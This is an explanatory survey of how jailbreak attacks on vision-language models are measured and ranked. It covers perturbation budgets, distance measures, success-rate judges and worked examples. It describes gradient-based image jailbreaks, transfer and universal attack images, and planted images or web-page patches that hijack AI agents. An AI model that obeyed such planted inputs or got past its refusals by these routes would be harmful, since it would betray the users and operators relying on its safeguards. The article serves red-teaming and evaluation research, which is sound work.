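# Comparing jailbreak methods that use different perturbation budgets

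## Jailbreak attacks, success rates and perturbation budgets

A jailbreak attack changes the input to an AI model so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The change may be a reworded question, a photograph with faint noise added, or a picture made from scratch. Researchers build such attacks to test a model's safeguards, and they usually rank them by success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The success rate depends on the limits placed on the attacker. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change to the picture that the test permits. Two attacks can reach the same success rate under very different budgets.

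### Refusals, judges and success rates

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually train a language model to refuse. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous corpus, much of it from the internet, and picks up harmful material in the process. Developers then train it further on answers that people have scored or ranked, so that it follows ordinary instructions and declines dangerous ones. Those examples cannot cover everything a user might type or show in a picture, and jailbreaks exploit the inputs they leave out.

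Measuring a jailbreak requires a model to attack, a fixed list of harmful requests (the request set), and a judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful, under a stated budget. Suppose that, under attack, a model refuses six of ten requests, gives usable harmful answers to three, and only rephrases the last. A judge that checks the content of the answers counts three successes, an ASR of 30%, while one that only searches for refusal phrases like "I'm sorry" counts four, an ASR of 40%.

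An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three language models with the same 50 requests. One attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Guarani and translates the answer back. It scored 96.0% when the judge was a list of refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness. The researchers then read the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 of the 50 only turned the request back into English. When asked for a letter falsely accusing someone to their employer, the model returned a sentence restating the task. Both types of judge are in common use. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's judging methods into human raters, a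 toxicity-scoring service called Perspective API, language models, keyword lists and custom schemes.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A vision-language model takes both images and text. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. It receives an image as a grid of numbers whose size is height times width times the number of colour channels, normally three (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). In an ordinary image file, each number ranges from 0 to 255. A vision encoder cuts the grid into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside its text tokens.

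*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image size and token count for one family of models. These models split an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches (64 rows of 64), then average neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. An attacker can adjust every one of the image's colour values, of which there are about 2.4 million.

All of these calculations are smooth, so an attacker can use calculus to work back from the output to the pixels. One pass through the model gives the gradient for the whole image, which shows whether slightly increasing each colour value would make a given output more or less likely, and by how much. Text can't be adjusted gradually in this way because there is no word halfway between two others. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, call this a fundamental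 difficulty for attacks on text. They also built test cases that were known to have a working adversarial text, and the leading text attacks of the time failed to find it. A low attack success rate (ASR) may therefore reflect a weak search rather than a robust model.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4. In this model, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens and has about 10^362,507 possible values, compared with 10^128 for 32 words drawn from a dictionary of 10,000. The text search used roughly 12 times as much computation as the image search, but the image with no limit on its pixels still did better in all four categories of harmful request. The researchers cautioned that no theory guarantees this result and that a better text search could narrow the gap.

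### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method for images is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference attack for image classifiers. A perturbation is the change an attack makes to an input, and the attacker first fixes a set of allowed perturbations around the original image. The search then repeatedly shifts every colour value a small step in the direction that, according to the gradient, brings the model closer to the error the attacker wants. After each step, it clips any value that has left the allowed set, moving it back to the nearest edge.

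Suppose a picture has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and the attack has a limit of 8 and steps of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, four steps might bring the pixels to 108, 142 and 208. A fifth step would give 110, 140 and 210, but clipping returns them to 108, 142 and 208. The search may run for thousands of rounds (Qi and colleagues used 5,000), but no pixel ends a round further from its original value than the limit allows. The researcher chooses this limit, written ε, before the attack starts.

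Mądry and colleagues tested the search inside that limit by restarting it from 100,000 random points around single images, and it kept ending at nearly the same level of error. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so it does not establish whether the same is true of vision-language models.

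A larger perturbation budget (ε) generally helps the attacker, but more on some models than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) covers attacks that aim to make a model misread an image in a way the attacker chose, rather than jailbreaks. Their success rate exceeded 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets but stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget.

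### L∞, L2 and L0

Distortion is the measured size of a perturbation, and there are several ways to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three in common use:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the root.
- L0 is the number of pixels that changed at all. A colour pixel counts once, however many of its three colours moved.

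The three-pixel picture shows how they differ.

| Picture | Pixel values | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 150, 200 | – | – | – |
| Change A | 108, 142, 208 | 8/255 | 13.9/255 | 3 |
| Change B | 100, 150, 212 | 12/255 | 12/255 | 1 |

Change A alters every pixel slightly, while change B alters one pixel by a somewhat larger amount. A is smaller under L∞, but B is smaller under L2 and L0. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would allow A and exclude B, while an L2 limit of 13/255 would allow B and exclude A.

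Most work on image jailbreaks uses an L∞ limit, which caps how far any single pixel value may change. In a colour image, the cap applies to the red, green and blue values separately. The limit is often written as a fraction of 255 because 8-bit image files store each value as an integer from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 steps becomes 8/255, or about 0.03. Some papers write the limit as a decimal instead, such as ε = 0.05, which is just under 13/255.

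Studies differ on how visible a perturbation is at a given ε. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by about 3% of the full range, and 16/255 by about 6%. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side. On average, they rated changes of up to 8/255 between invisible and noticeable but not annoying, while ratings at 16/255 and 32/255 moved well towards annoying. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people using small photographs of birds. Most participants noticed the alteration from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% did at 8/255. But in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), people shown a mix of altered and clean images identified only 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42%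 at 16/255.

Different photographs and instructions probably explain some of that disagreement, but the attack matters too. Zhao and colleagues tested attacks that change how a model describes an image, which are not jailbreaks. They also showed ten people 40 images altered by four methods, all at 16/255, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants chose 84% of one method's images and 30% of another's. Because they had to choose half the images, these percentages rank the methods against each other and are not detection rates. Evidently, images under the same L∞ limit can differ considerably in how altered they look to people, which supports Carlini and Wagner's caveat that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

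At 64/255, each value can move by a quarter of the range, so a mid-grey pixel of 128 can land anywhere from 64 to 192. A viewer should expect heavy, obvious patterning, though the original subject may still be recognisable. At 255/255, a black pixel can turn white, so the starting picture no longer constrains the result. Qi and colleagues started their version of this unconstrained attack from random noise instead of a photograph.

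### What the attacker can reach

Projected gradient descent uses gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack that uses both is called a white-box attack, and anyone can mount one on a model whose developer has published the weights. An attacker targeting a commercial service usually has query-only access, which means they can only send inputs and read the answers. They can still use a transfer attack, which doesn't require the target's weights, by preparing the image on a model whose weights are available and then using it on the target.

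Attack images can lose much of their effect when transferred to another model. Qi and colleagues tested their images with prompts designed to draw out toxic text. LLaVA, a model with comparatively strong safety training, produced toxic text in 9.2% of cases with no attack and in 52.3% with an image prepared on LLaVA itself. Images prepared on two other models raised the rate to only 17.9% and 20.6%. Each attack figure is the strongest result from four perturbation budgets, so the comparison does not hold ε fixed.

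Attacks also differ in how many images they need. A per-request attack prepares a new image for every harmful request. A universal image is one altered image meant to work with many different requests. Qi and colleagues paired theirs with 40 requests they had written by hand. More recently, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, reported success rates of up to 93% on some models with a single image. At the same ε, the best image for a particular request does at least as well on that request as any universal image. But a universal image takes far less computation across many requests, because the attacker runs the search only once.

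### Four kinds of budget

An attack can spend distortion, attempts, computation and access, and more of any one of them can raise the ASR.

The budget ε limits how much an attack can distort an original image, so it doesn't apply to attacks that don't start from one. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) covers such attacks, which carry the harmful request in the content of a picture, for instance as a visual cipher. Even for altered photographs, whether distortion should count depends on who is attacking, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a user jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't need stealth.

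Attempts are easier to count. The unit is the target call, which is one answer generated by the model under attack. Many papers report best-of-K success, which counts a request as broken if at least one of K attempts succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that repetition alone can raise an attack's success rate from 1% per independent attempt to about 60% over 90 attempts. The study of visual ciphers and similar attacks reports success rates on six leading models for both one attempt and the best of five.

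Computation covers the work behind those attempts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts it in FLOPs (floating-point operations) and includes any helper model or judge that the attack uses. Attacks that make the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one text attack submitted a single answer per request for judging, but only after 250 rounds of search with 512 candidates in each. Another drew up to nine answers from the target and used no gradients.

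An attacker's access to a model has no natural unit. Weights are more useful to an attacker than queries, but there is no general way to calculate how many queries would make up for not having the weights.

Published rankings rarely compare jailbreaks under fully matched conditions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 on a system where an older one scores 0.40. They liken concluding that the new method is better to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, which would be invalid however many patients took part. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that comparisons across papers are difficult because each paper may report its attack's best case, and some attacks depend on their settings much more than others. If the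 0.65 came from an unconstrained image and the best of five attempts, and the 0.40 from one attempt at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the gap could reflect the looser budget and extra attempts rather than a stronger attack.

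## Why one success rate at one budget can rank attacks wrongly

Success rates can rank attacks wrongly for two reasons. If researchers gave the attacks unequal budgets, one may score higher because it could change the image more. Even if both attacks had the same budget, a different budget might have reversed their order.

The benchmark *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives attacks unequal budgets because it runs each one with the settings in its original paper. Forcing one budget on all of them might change how a method was meant to work. *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges that success rate alone can't compare attacks with very different budgets, so it also plots success rate against the average number of tokens per query. PAIR and GTA have high success rates but use far more tokens than three other attacks with competitive rates.

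### A worked example with ten requests

Suppose attacks A and B both alter a photograph, and a researcher knows the smallest ε at which each attack breaks each of ten requests. The numbers below are invented, and each list runs from the attack's easiest request to its hardest.

| Attack | Smallest successful ε (in 255ths) |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8, 8, 12, 40, 64, and three requests it never breaks |
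| B | 10, 12, 14, 15, 20, 24, 28, 30, 48, and one request it never breaks |

The ASR at any budget is the share of the ten requests whose number is at or below that budget. At 16/255, for instance, A breaks five requests and B breaks four.

| Budget | ASR of A | ASR of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 40% | 0% | A by 40 points |
| 16/255 | 50% | 40% | A by 10 points |
| 32/255 | 50% | 80% | B by 30 points |
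| 64/255 | 70% | 90% | B by 20 points |

Attack A succeeds on half the requests with very small perturbations, but on few more as the budget grows. Attack B needs at least 10/255 to succeed on any request, but succeeds on almost all of them by 48/255. Their success rates are equal at 20/255, and B's is higher from 24/255 onwards. Every row of the table compares the attacks fairly at equal budgets, but a researcher who tested only at 16/255 would call A the stronger attack, and one who tested only at 32/255 would choose B.

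Suppose a paper reports A at 64/255 and B at 16/255. A scores 70% and B scores 40%, so A appears to lead by 30 points. With both attacks at 16/255, A would lead by only 10 points, and with both at 64/255, it would trail by 20. With A at 16/255 and B at 64/255, B would lead by 40 points.

Testing at a second budget helps, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. In this example, A is better at both 8/255 and 16/255, so testing at those two budgets would miss the reversal just above 16/255. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved for image classifiers that, given any two sets of budgets with none in common, a dataset and two classifiers can be constructed such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Of the 22 robustness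 papers they checked from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve gave results for a single budget and only five examined a wide range.

### When an unequal comparison is still informative

An unequal comparison can still be informative if the winner spent no more of any resource than the loser. This is the dominance rule. In the worked example, B at 32/255 scores 80% and A at 64/255 scores 70%, so B wins with half the budget. If a larger budget never lowers either attack's ASR, then for any ε between 32/255 and 64/255:

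B(ε) ≥ B(32) = 80% > 70% = A(64) ≥ A(ε)

B must therefore lead throughout that range, even though the researcher never tested the two attacks at the same budget. The rule implies nothing about budgets below 32/255, and A leads at 16/255. It also doesn't support ranking A above B by comparing A at 64/255 with B at 16/255, because A had four times B's budget.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to text attacks, using the economics term Pareto dominance. They count calls to the target and calls to a helper model that writes the attack prompts. For a given success rate, one method dominates another if it needs no more calls of either kind and strictly fewer of at least one. Often neither method dominates the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the ReNeLLM attack generally needed the fewest target calls but more helper calls than its rivals.

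The rule covers every resource, including any used before the attack begins. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) limited its image attack to a perturbation of 16/255 and 1,000 rounds of search, compared with 255/255 and 5,000 rounds for an older attack. But its preparation included generating 20 responses for each training input, which took about four hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

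Distortion can be hard to compare when one of the attacks has no ε. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) tests an image attack that has no fixed cap on the change to each pixel and instead minimises a weighted sum of the distortion and a measure of how far the model is from producing harmful text. The paper uses two scores of visual similarity to compare this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different they look and equals 0 when they are identical. The last column below gives the share of answers from the model BLIP-2 that showed at least one kind of toxicity. That share was 33.7% with an unaltered image.

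| Attack on BLIP-2 | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 16/255 | 0.598 | 0.478 | 62.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 32/255 | 0.313 | 0.660 | 64.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 64/255 | 0.131 | 0.851 | 61.5% |
| JaiLIP | 0.474 | 0.628 | 69.2% |

JaiLIP satisfies the distortion part of the rule against the attacks at 32/255 and 64/255, since it scores higher and distorts the image less on both SSIM and LPIPS. It also beats the attack at 16/255 by 6.4 points but distorts the image more, so we can't tell whether that gain comes from a better method or a looser budget. Mia and Amini describe their images as visually comparable to those at 16/255. Their SSIM figures partly support this, but on LPIPS JaiLIP is much closer to the attack at 32/255.

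### What the dominance rule assumes

The rule assumes that a larger budget never lowers an attack's success rate. This is certain for a perfect attacker, because every image allowed at 32/255 is also allowed at 64/255, but real searches can do worse with a larger budget. When Qi and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4, their success rate on requests expressing malice towards humanity was 50.0% at 16/255, 73.3% at 32/255, 53.3% at 64/255 and 63.3% with no limit. A new attack that scored 60% on those requests at 32/255 would seem to dominate the older attack, which scored 53.3% at 64/255, but would lose to it by 13 points if both were tested at 32/255.

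Chance may explain much of that pattern. Judging from the percentages, the category held only three requests, with ten answers to each. But Qi and colleagues also ran 1,225 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, and repeated the test three times. The share of answers containing profanity fell from 49.6% at 64/255 to 43.3% with no limit, a drop several times larger than the variation between runs. The starting point could explain this drop, since only the unconstrained search began from random noise.

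Another possible reason is that the search doesn't directly maximise the success rate. Qi and colleagues optimised their image to make the model more likely to produce 66 particular derogatory sentences, then tested it on other requests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, found that images optimised in this way were much less effective on requests that weren't openly toxic. A larger budget may let the search fit the 66 sentences more closely without making the image more effective on other requests. Researchers can avoid underrating the lower-scoring attack for this reason by also running it at smaller budgets, since an attacker with a limit of 64/255 can use an image made at 32/255.

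The rule also assumes that the losing attack was well tuned. Mia and Amini chose the weight in their own attack, JaiLIP, from a grid of values, settling on 0.01 for BLIP-2 and 1.0 for MiniGPT-4. They ran projected gradient descent with a fixed step size of 1/255 at all three budgets, and its success on BLIP-2 barely changed between 16/255 and 64/255. This kind of attack may not be able to do much better on that model, or it may have needed different settings to use the larger budget. Both explanations fit the results, but if the second is right, JaiLIP's lead comes partly from tuning.

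*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measures how much tuning could matter by dividing the gap between an attack's best and average success rates across its settings by the best rate. An attack that reaches 80% at its best and 50% on average scores 0.375. If that attack ran at a typical setting and lost to a rival by 50% to 60%, careful tuning would turn the 10-point loss into a 20-point win. An attack with a score near 0 on this measure would gain almost nothing from tuning, so its loss to a rival is more convincing.

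Weak search methods raise the same difficulty. Qi and colleagues ran a text attack with no limit on how strange the text could look and with far more computation than their image attack. It still made less progress towards the shared objective than the image search did at 16/255. This resembles a win by dominance for the image attack, although pixel distortion has no equivalent in text. But the text search may have been weak, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

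### Saturation

A large enough budget can hide the differences between attacks. Once every method breaks nearly every request, their ASRs are all close to 100%, an effect called saturation. If one attack needs 4/255 to break each request and another needs 60/255, both score 100% at a budget of 64/255, although the first needs only a fifteenth of the distortion.

A large budget of attempts can saturate a test in the same way. He and colleagues ran 11 text attacks on 200 harmful requests, with a budget of 100 target calls per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, six of the attacks scored between 91.5% and 99%. CodeAttack, which has only eight fixed templates, reached 95.5%, just one request short of the 96.0% reached by an attack that keeps sampling random variations of the prompt. Five of the six attacks could use the full budget, and their average number of target calls per request ranged from 2.5 to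 27.4, an elevenfold difference that isn't visible in the success rates.

Saturation depends on the target as well as the budget. On one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the same six attacks scored from 0% to 97%. A researcher whose results have saturated can therefore tighten the budget or choose a more robust model. But if the budget is too tight or the model too robust, scores fall close to zero and are just as hard to rank. Phi-3.5-Vision, which resisted nearly every attempt in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, would be a poor choice for comparing attacks that make a model misread an image.

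A large budget can still be useful if the scores level off below 100%. In the worked example, A never exceeds 70% and B never exceeds 90%, however large ε becomes. These limits measure the share of requests each attack can break at all. The scores at 8/255 and 16/255 measure the share each attack can break with small changes, and A does better at both budgets.

### How often rankings change with ε

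The clearest measurements of unstable rankings concern defences of image classifiers. A defence here is a classifier trained or modified to keep labelling a picture correctly when an attacker alters it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 defences for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and ten for ImageNet, a dataset of larger ones. They ranked them by the share of 1,000 images each still labelled correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at each of ten values of the perturbation budget ε. Across those budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks under L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under L∞.

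Some of those rank changes may reflect tiny differences in score. Scionis and colleagues give no margins of error for the ranks, and several defences are nearly tied. At the customary L2 limit for CIFAR-10, six of the 20 score between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a change of just over three points could move one of them past the other five. Other reversals are much harder to dismiss. One CIFAR-10 defence leads another by 71.1% to 58.9% at that limit but falls behind it at larger budgets. Under L∞, the researchers found only one pair that changes order above the customary limit, which suggests that most L∞ rank changes happen at smaller budgets.

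Earlier studies found similar reversals. Risse and colleagues compared four methods of training robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 under L∞. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, had the lowest error of the four at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that a defence called TRADES was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, but less accurate at 0.15, or about 38/255. At the common test budget of 8/255, TRADES was 56.8% accurate under one of the attacks and adversarial training was 48.3% accurate, so a test at that budget alone would not have shown the reversal.

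These studies compare classifiers under a fixed attack, whereas a jailbreak ranking compares attacks on a fixed model. The reasoning about crossing curves applies to both, because each method has a success rate at every ε and the order at one ε may differ from the order at another. However, we can't infer how many jailbreaks would change rank by five places or more from the fact that 17 of 20 defences did. Jailbreak scores also vary in ways that classifier scores don't, because a judge has to decide whether each answer is harmful, which is harder than recognising a wrong label, and the model may answer the same request differently each time.

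In results from Qi and colleagues, the ranking of two jailbreaks on requests for disinformation depends on the image perturbation budget, ε. The budget doesn't apply to their text attack, which succeeds on 68.9% of these requests. Their image attack succeeds on 58.9% at 16/255 and 74.4% at 32/255, so it trails the text attack at the smaller budget and leads at the larger one. In the other three categories of request, the image attack leads at every budget. Rankings of text jailbreaks can also reverse with the number of attempts. He and colleagues found that one attack led another by 17 points at five calls to the target model but trailed it by 4.5 points at 100. Nguyen and colleagues turned a 32-point lead into a 50-point deficit by changing both how many attempts two attacks had and how one of them organised its search.

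## Choosing which budget to hold equal and how to measure it

Which budget to hold equal depends on who is attacking whom. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants forbidden answers from a chatbot, from a malicious third party, who plants data for someone else's assistant to read. The user supplies the image and reads the answer, so the alteration doesn't need to be hidden from anyone. The third party may have to get the image past an honest person, and a visible alteration can ruin the attack.

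### Who sees the image

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they may submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from a given image, and a person must not be able to tell the altered version from it.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the changes may be obvious, as long as the content of the given image survives.
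- Non-suspicious input: any image will do if it looks real.
- Content-constrained input: any image will do if it has certain content, such as a cat.
- Unconstrained input: anything will do.

A small perturbation budget (ε) corresponds most closely to the first group, and Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case that required it. The second group includes someone who streams a pirated boxing match and wants to evade copyright detection. The viewers tolerate heavy cropping because they only want to watch the fight. A user jailbreaking their own chatbot belongs in the last group.

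Some later attacks on vision-language models come close. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six commercial models whether the events were real. The models called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of trials. The attack works only if the person asking sees an ordinary photograph, though it is not a jailbreak, because each model accurately reports what it perceives. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who posts altered pictures of pets and landscapes online. When people download these pictures and upload them to an editing service, its safety filter rejects harmless requests.

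Someone who downloads a stranger's landscape photo never sees the original, so the altered version only has to look normal. A different photo with no visible flaws would also pass, however far its pixels were from the original. A limit on distance from the original matters more for a famous photo that viewers remember.

Such an attack also doesn't become useless at a sharp threshold. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 8/255. Their attempts to make models mistake one celebrity for another almost never succeeded at 4/255 but succeeded far more often at 16/255. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed 32/255. Some alterations were visible on high-resolution images even at 4/255 or 8/255, but an attacker spreading misinformation can still benefit from fooling only some viewers.

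Some malicious users need to limit distortion too. The same researchers altered photographs of public figures to make an image generator accept them, although it normally refuses to edit such photographs, and succeeded with 86 of 100 images. The changes can be noticeable as long as the person remains recognisable.

Other attackers control only part of what a model sees. In *AgentHijack* (2026), the attacker controls one visible region of a web page that an AI agent may visit while operating a computer, so the natural limit is the region's area. Attackers can face both kinds of limit at once. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) cites work by Aichberger and colleagues in which small patches, too faint for people to notice, hijacked agents that read the screen.

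| Attacker | What the image must do | Budget to hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| User jailbreaking their own chatbot | Nothing in particular | Attempts and computation |
| User who wants a forbidden edit | Keep its subject recognisable | Loss of content |
| Third party posting a photograph | Look ordinary to a viewer | Visible distortion |
| Third party with space on a web page | Fit in that space | Patch area |

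### The objection that pixel limits are irrelevant

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that there is no meaningful bound on the perturbation in a jailbreak. Researchers limited perturbations in attacks on image classifiers to keep the correct label the same. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct label and the attack has achieved nothing. But a chatbot should never produce certain harmful answers, whatever picture comes with the request, so the original image plays no part in deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Carlini and colleagues similarly saw "no inherent reason" to minimise distortion in their own attacks.

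The objection is correct about what a malicious user can do. A study of how much such a user could extract from a chatbot should include unconstrained images and give each method the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation. There are still reasons to measure distortion.

One reason to limit pixel changes is that the company running the chatbot may screen uploads, so even a user acting alone may need to hide the attack. When Zhang and colleagues showed models an original image beside its altered version, the models correctly identified the altered one because of its visible noise. But this supports a pixel limit only if ε predicts what a detector will catch, and these models could detect attacks made with small budgets. If detection is the concern, it makes more sense to require every attack to pass the same detector.

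A pixel limit also makes methods comparable, because two image attacks limited to 16/255 can search the same set of images, even if no real attacker would accept that limit. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that these limits allowed quantitative comparisons, and they regard the lack of an equivalent for language models as an obstacle to progress.

When an attack succeeds equally often on several models, the distortion it needs can still show which models are more fragile. Carlini and colleagues got toxic text from all four models they attacked, with a 100% success rate on each. The average L2 distortion was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the other averages are only about three to four and a half times as large as LLaVA's. The averages also reflect where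 each search stopped, so smaller perturbations might have worked.

*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats a larger ε as a harder test. The researchers made universal jailbreak images at 16/255 and 128/255, and focused on the larger budget to test their hardened vision encoder more severely.

### Choosing a distance measure

Researchers often choose a distance measure out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, the family that includes L∞, L2 and L0. Of those 27, half used them because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

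L∞ suits an attacker who can make slight changes across the whole image, but it doesn't measure how many pixels change. L0, or patch area, measures only that number and not the size of each change, so it suits an attacker who controls one region. L2 depends on both, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same L2 size as a small change to many.

The choice of measure can also favour one attack over another. JaiLIP, the attack by Mia and Amini, penalises the mean squared error between the original and altered images, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of colour values. It can therefore make large changes to a few pixels if the others barely change. An L∞ comparison would count only the largest change, while an L2 comparison would favour JaiLIP over an attack designed for an L∞ limit. Researchers should choose the measure before seeing the results and also report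 at least one other.

All pixel norms compare two images position by position, which is not how people compare them. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but produces a large pixel distance. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while producing only a small distance.

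Perceptual measures such as SSIM and LPIPS are meant to correct this. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested people on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS scores from the neural network AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how noticeable the attacks were, and even an untrained network did better than L2. The 2019 study, however, found that pixel norms, SSIM and a distance based on neural-network features all failed to fit human perception. Its focus on small changes may explain some of the disagreement, because a measure could separate faint attacks from glaring ones and still rank the faint ones poorly.

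Colour difference is another way to measure the budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses a formula called CIEDE2000, in which a difference below 1 is generally imperceptible and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. These thresholds are for a pair of colours, so they don't apply directly to the score for a whole image, which accumulates the differences across its pixels.

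Learned measures such as LPIPS can be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes changes that don't alter how similar two images look to people but often reverse a metric's result. *R-LPIPS* (2023) explains that these metrics inherit the weakness from the neural networks they rely on. An attack that minimises LPIPS might therefore score better without its images looking any closer to the originals. It is safer to compare attacks using a measure that none of them optimised, and to have people check a sample of the images.

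### How image size affects L2

L2 adds up changes over the whole image, so larger images can have larger distances even when no pixel changes any more than before. If every colour value moves by the full ε, the L2 distance is:

ε × √(3 × height × width)

The 3 is for the red, green and blue values of each pixel. At ε = 16/255, this gives the following results.

| Image size | Colour values | Largest L2 distance at 16/255 | Change per value if L2 is 24.3, spread evenly |
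|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 24.3 | 16/255 |
| 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 36.5 | 10.7/255 |
| 896 × 896 | 2,408,448 | 97.4 | 4/255 |

The last column shows that the same L2 limit becomes stricter as images grow. A limit of 24.3 lets an attacker move every value in the smallest image by 16 steps, but every value in the largest by only four. Dividing the L2 distance by the square root of the number of colour values gives the root-mean-square change, which does not depend on image size. If every value moves by 16 steps, it is 16/255 for all three images.

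Patch area needs a similar correction. A 50 × 50 pixel patch covers 5.0% of a 224 × 224 image but only 2.2% of a 336 × 336 image, so a comparison across image sizes should state the patch's share of the image as well as its pixel count.

An L∞ limit has the same numerical meaning at every image size, but it doesn't make images of different sizes equally hard to attack. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, note that LLaVA's 336 × 336 input gives an attacker more than twice as many values to adjust as the 224 × 224 inputs of two other models. They suggest that this could help an attacker find less visible perturbations.

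### Where to measure

The distortion in an uploaded file may differ from the distortion that reaches the model, because many systems resize images first. Suppose two neighbouring grey pixels have the value 100, and an attack changes them to 108 and 92. If the system shrinks the image by averaging the pair, the result is 100 again, so the distortion falls from 8/255 to zero. If the attack had raised both pixels to 108, the full 8/255 would have remained.

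If a person viewing the image must not notice the perturbation, researchers should measure it in the file at the size that person sees. If they want to compare how fragile models are, they should measure it in the resized image that enters the vision encoder. In either case, they should test success by sending the saved file through the whole system.

Encoders often rescale pixel values, which can accidentally change the limit. If an encoder divides values on the 0-to-1 scale by 0.27, a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.116. A researcher who applies the 8/255 limit after that division allows a change of only about 2/255 in the original pixel values.

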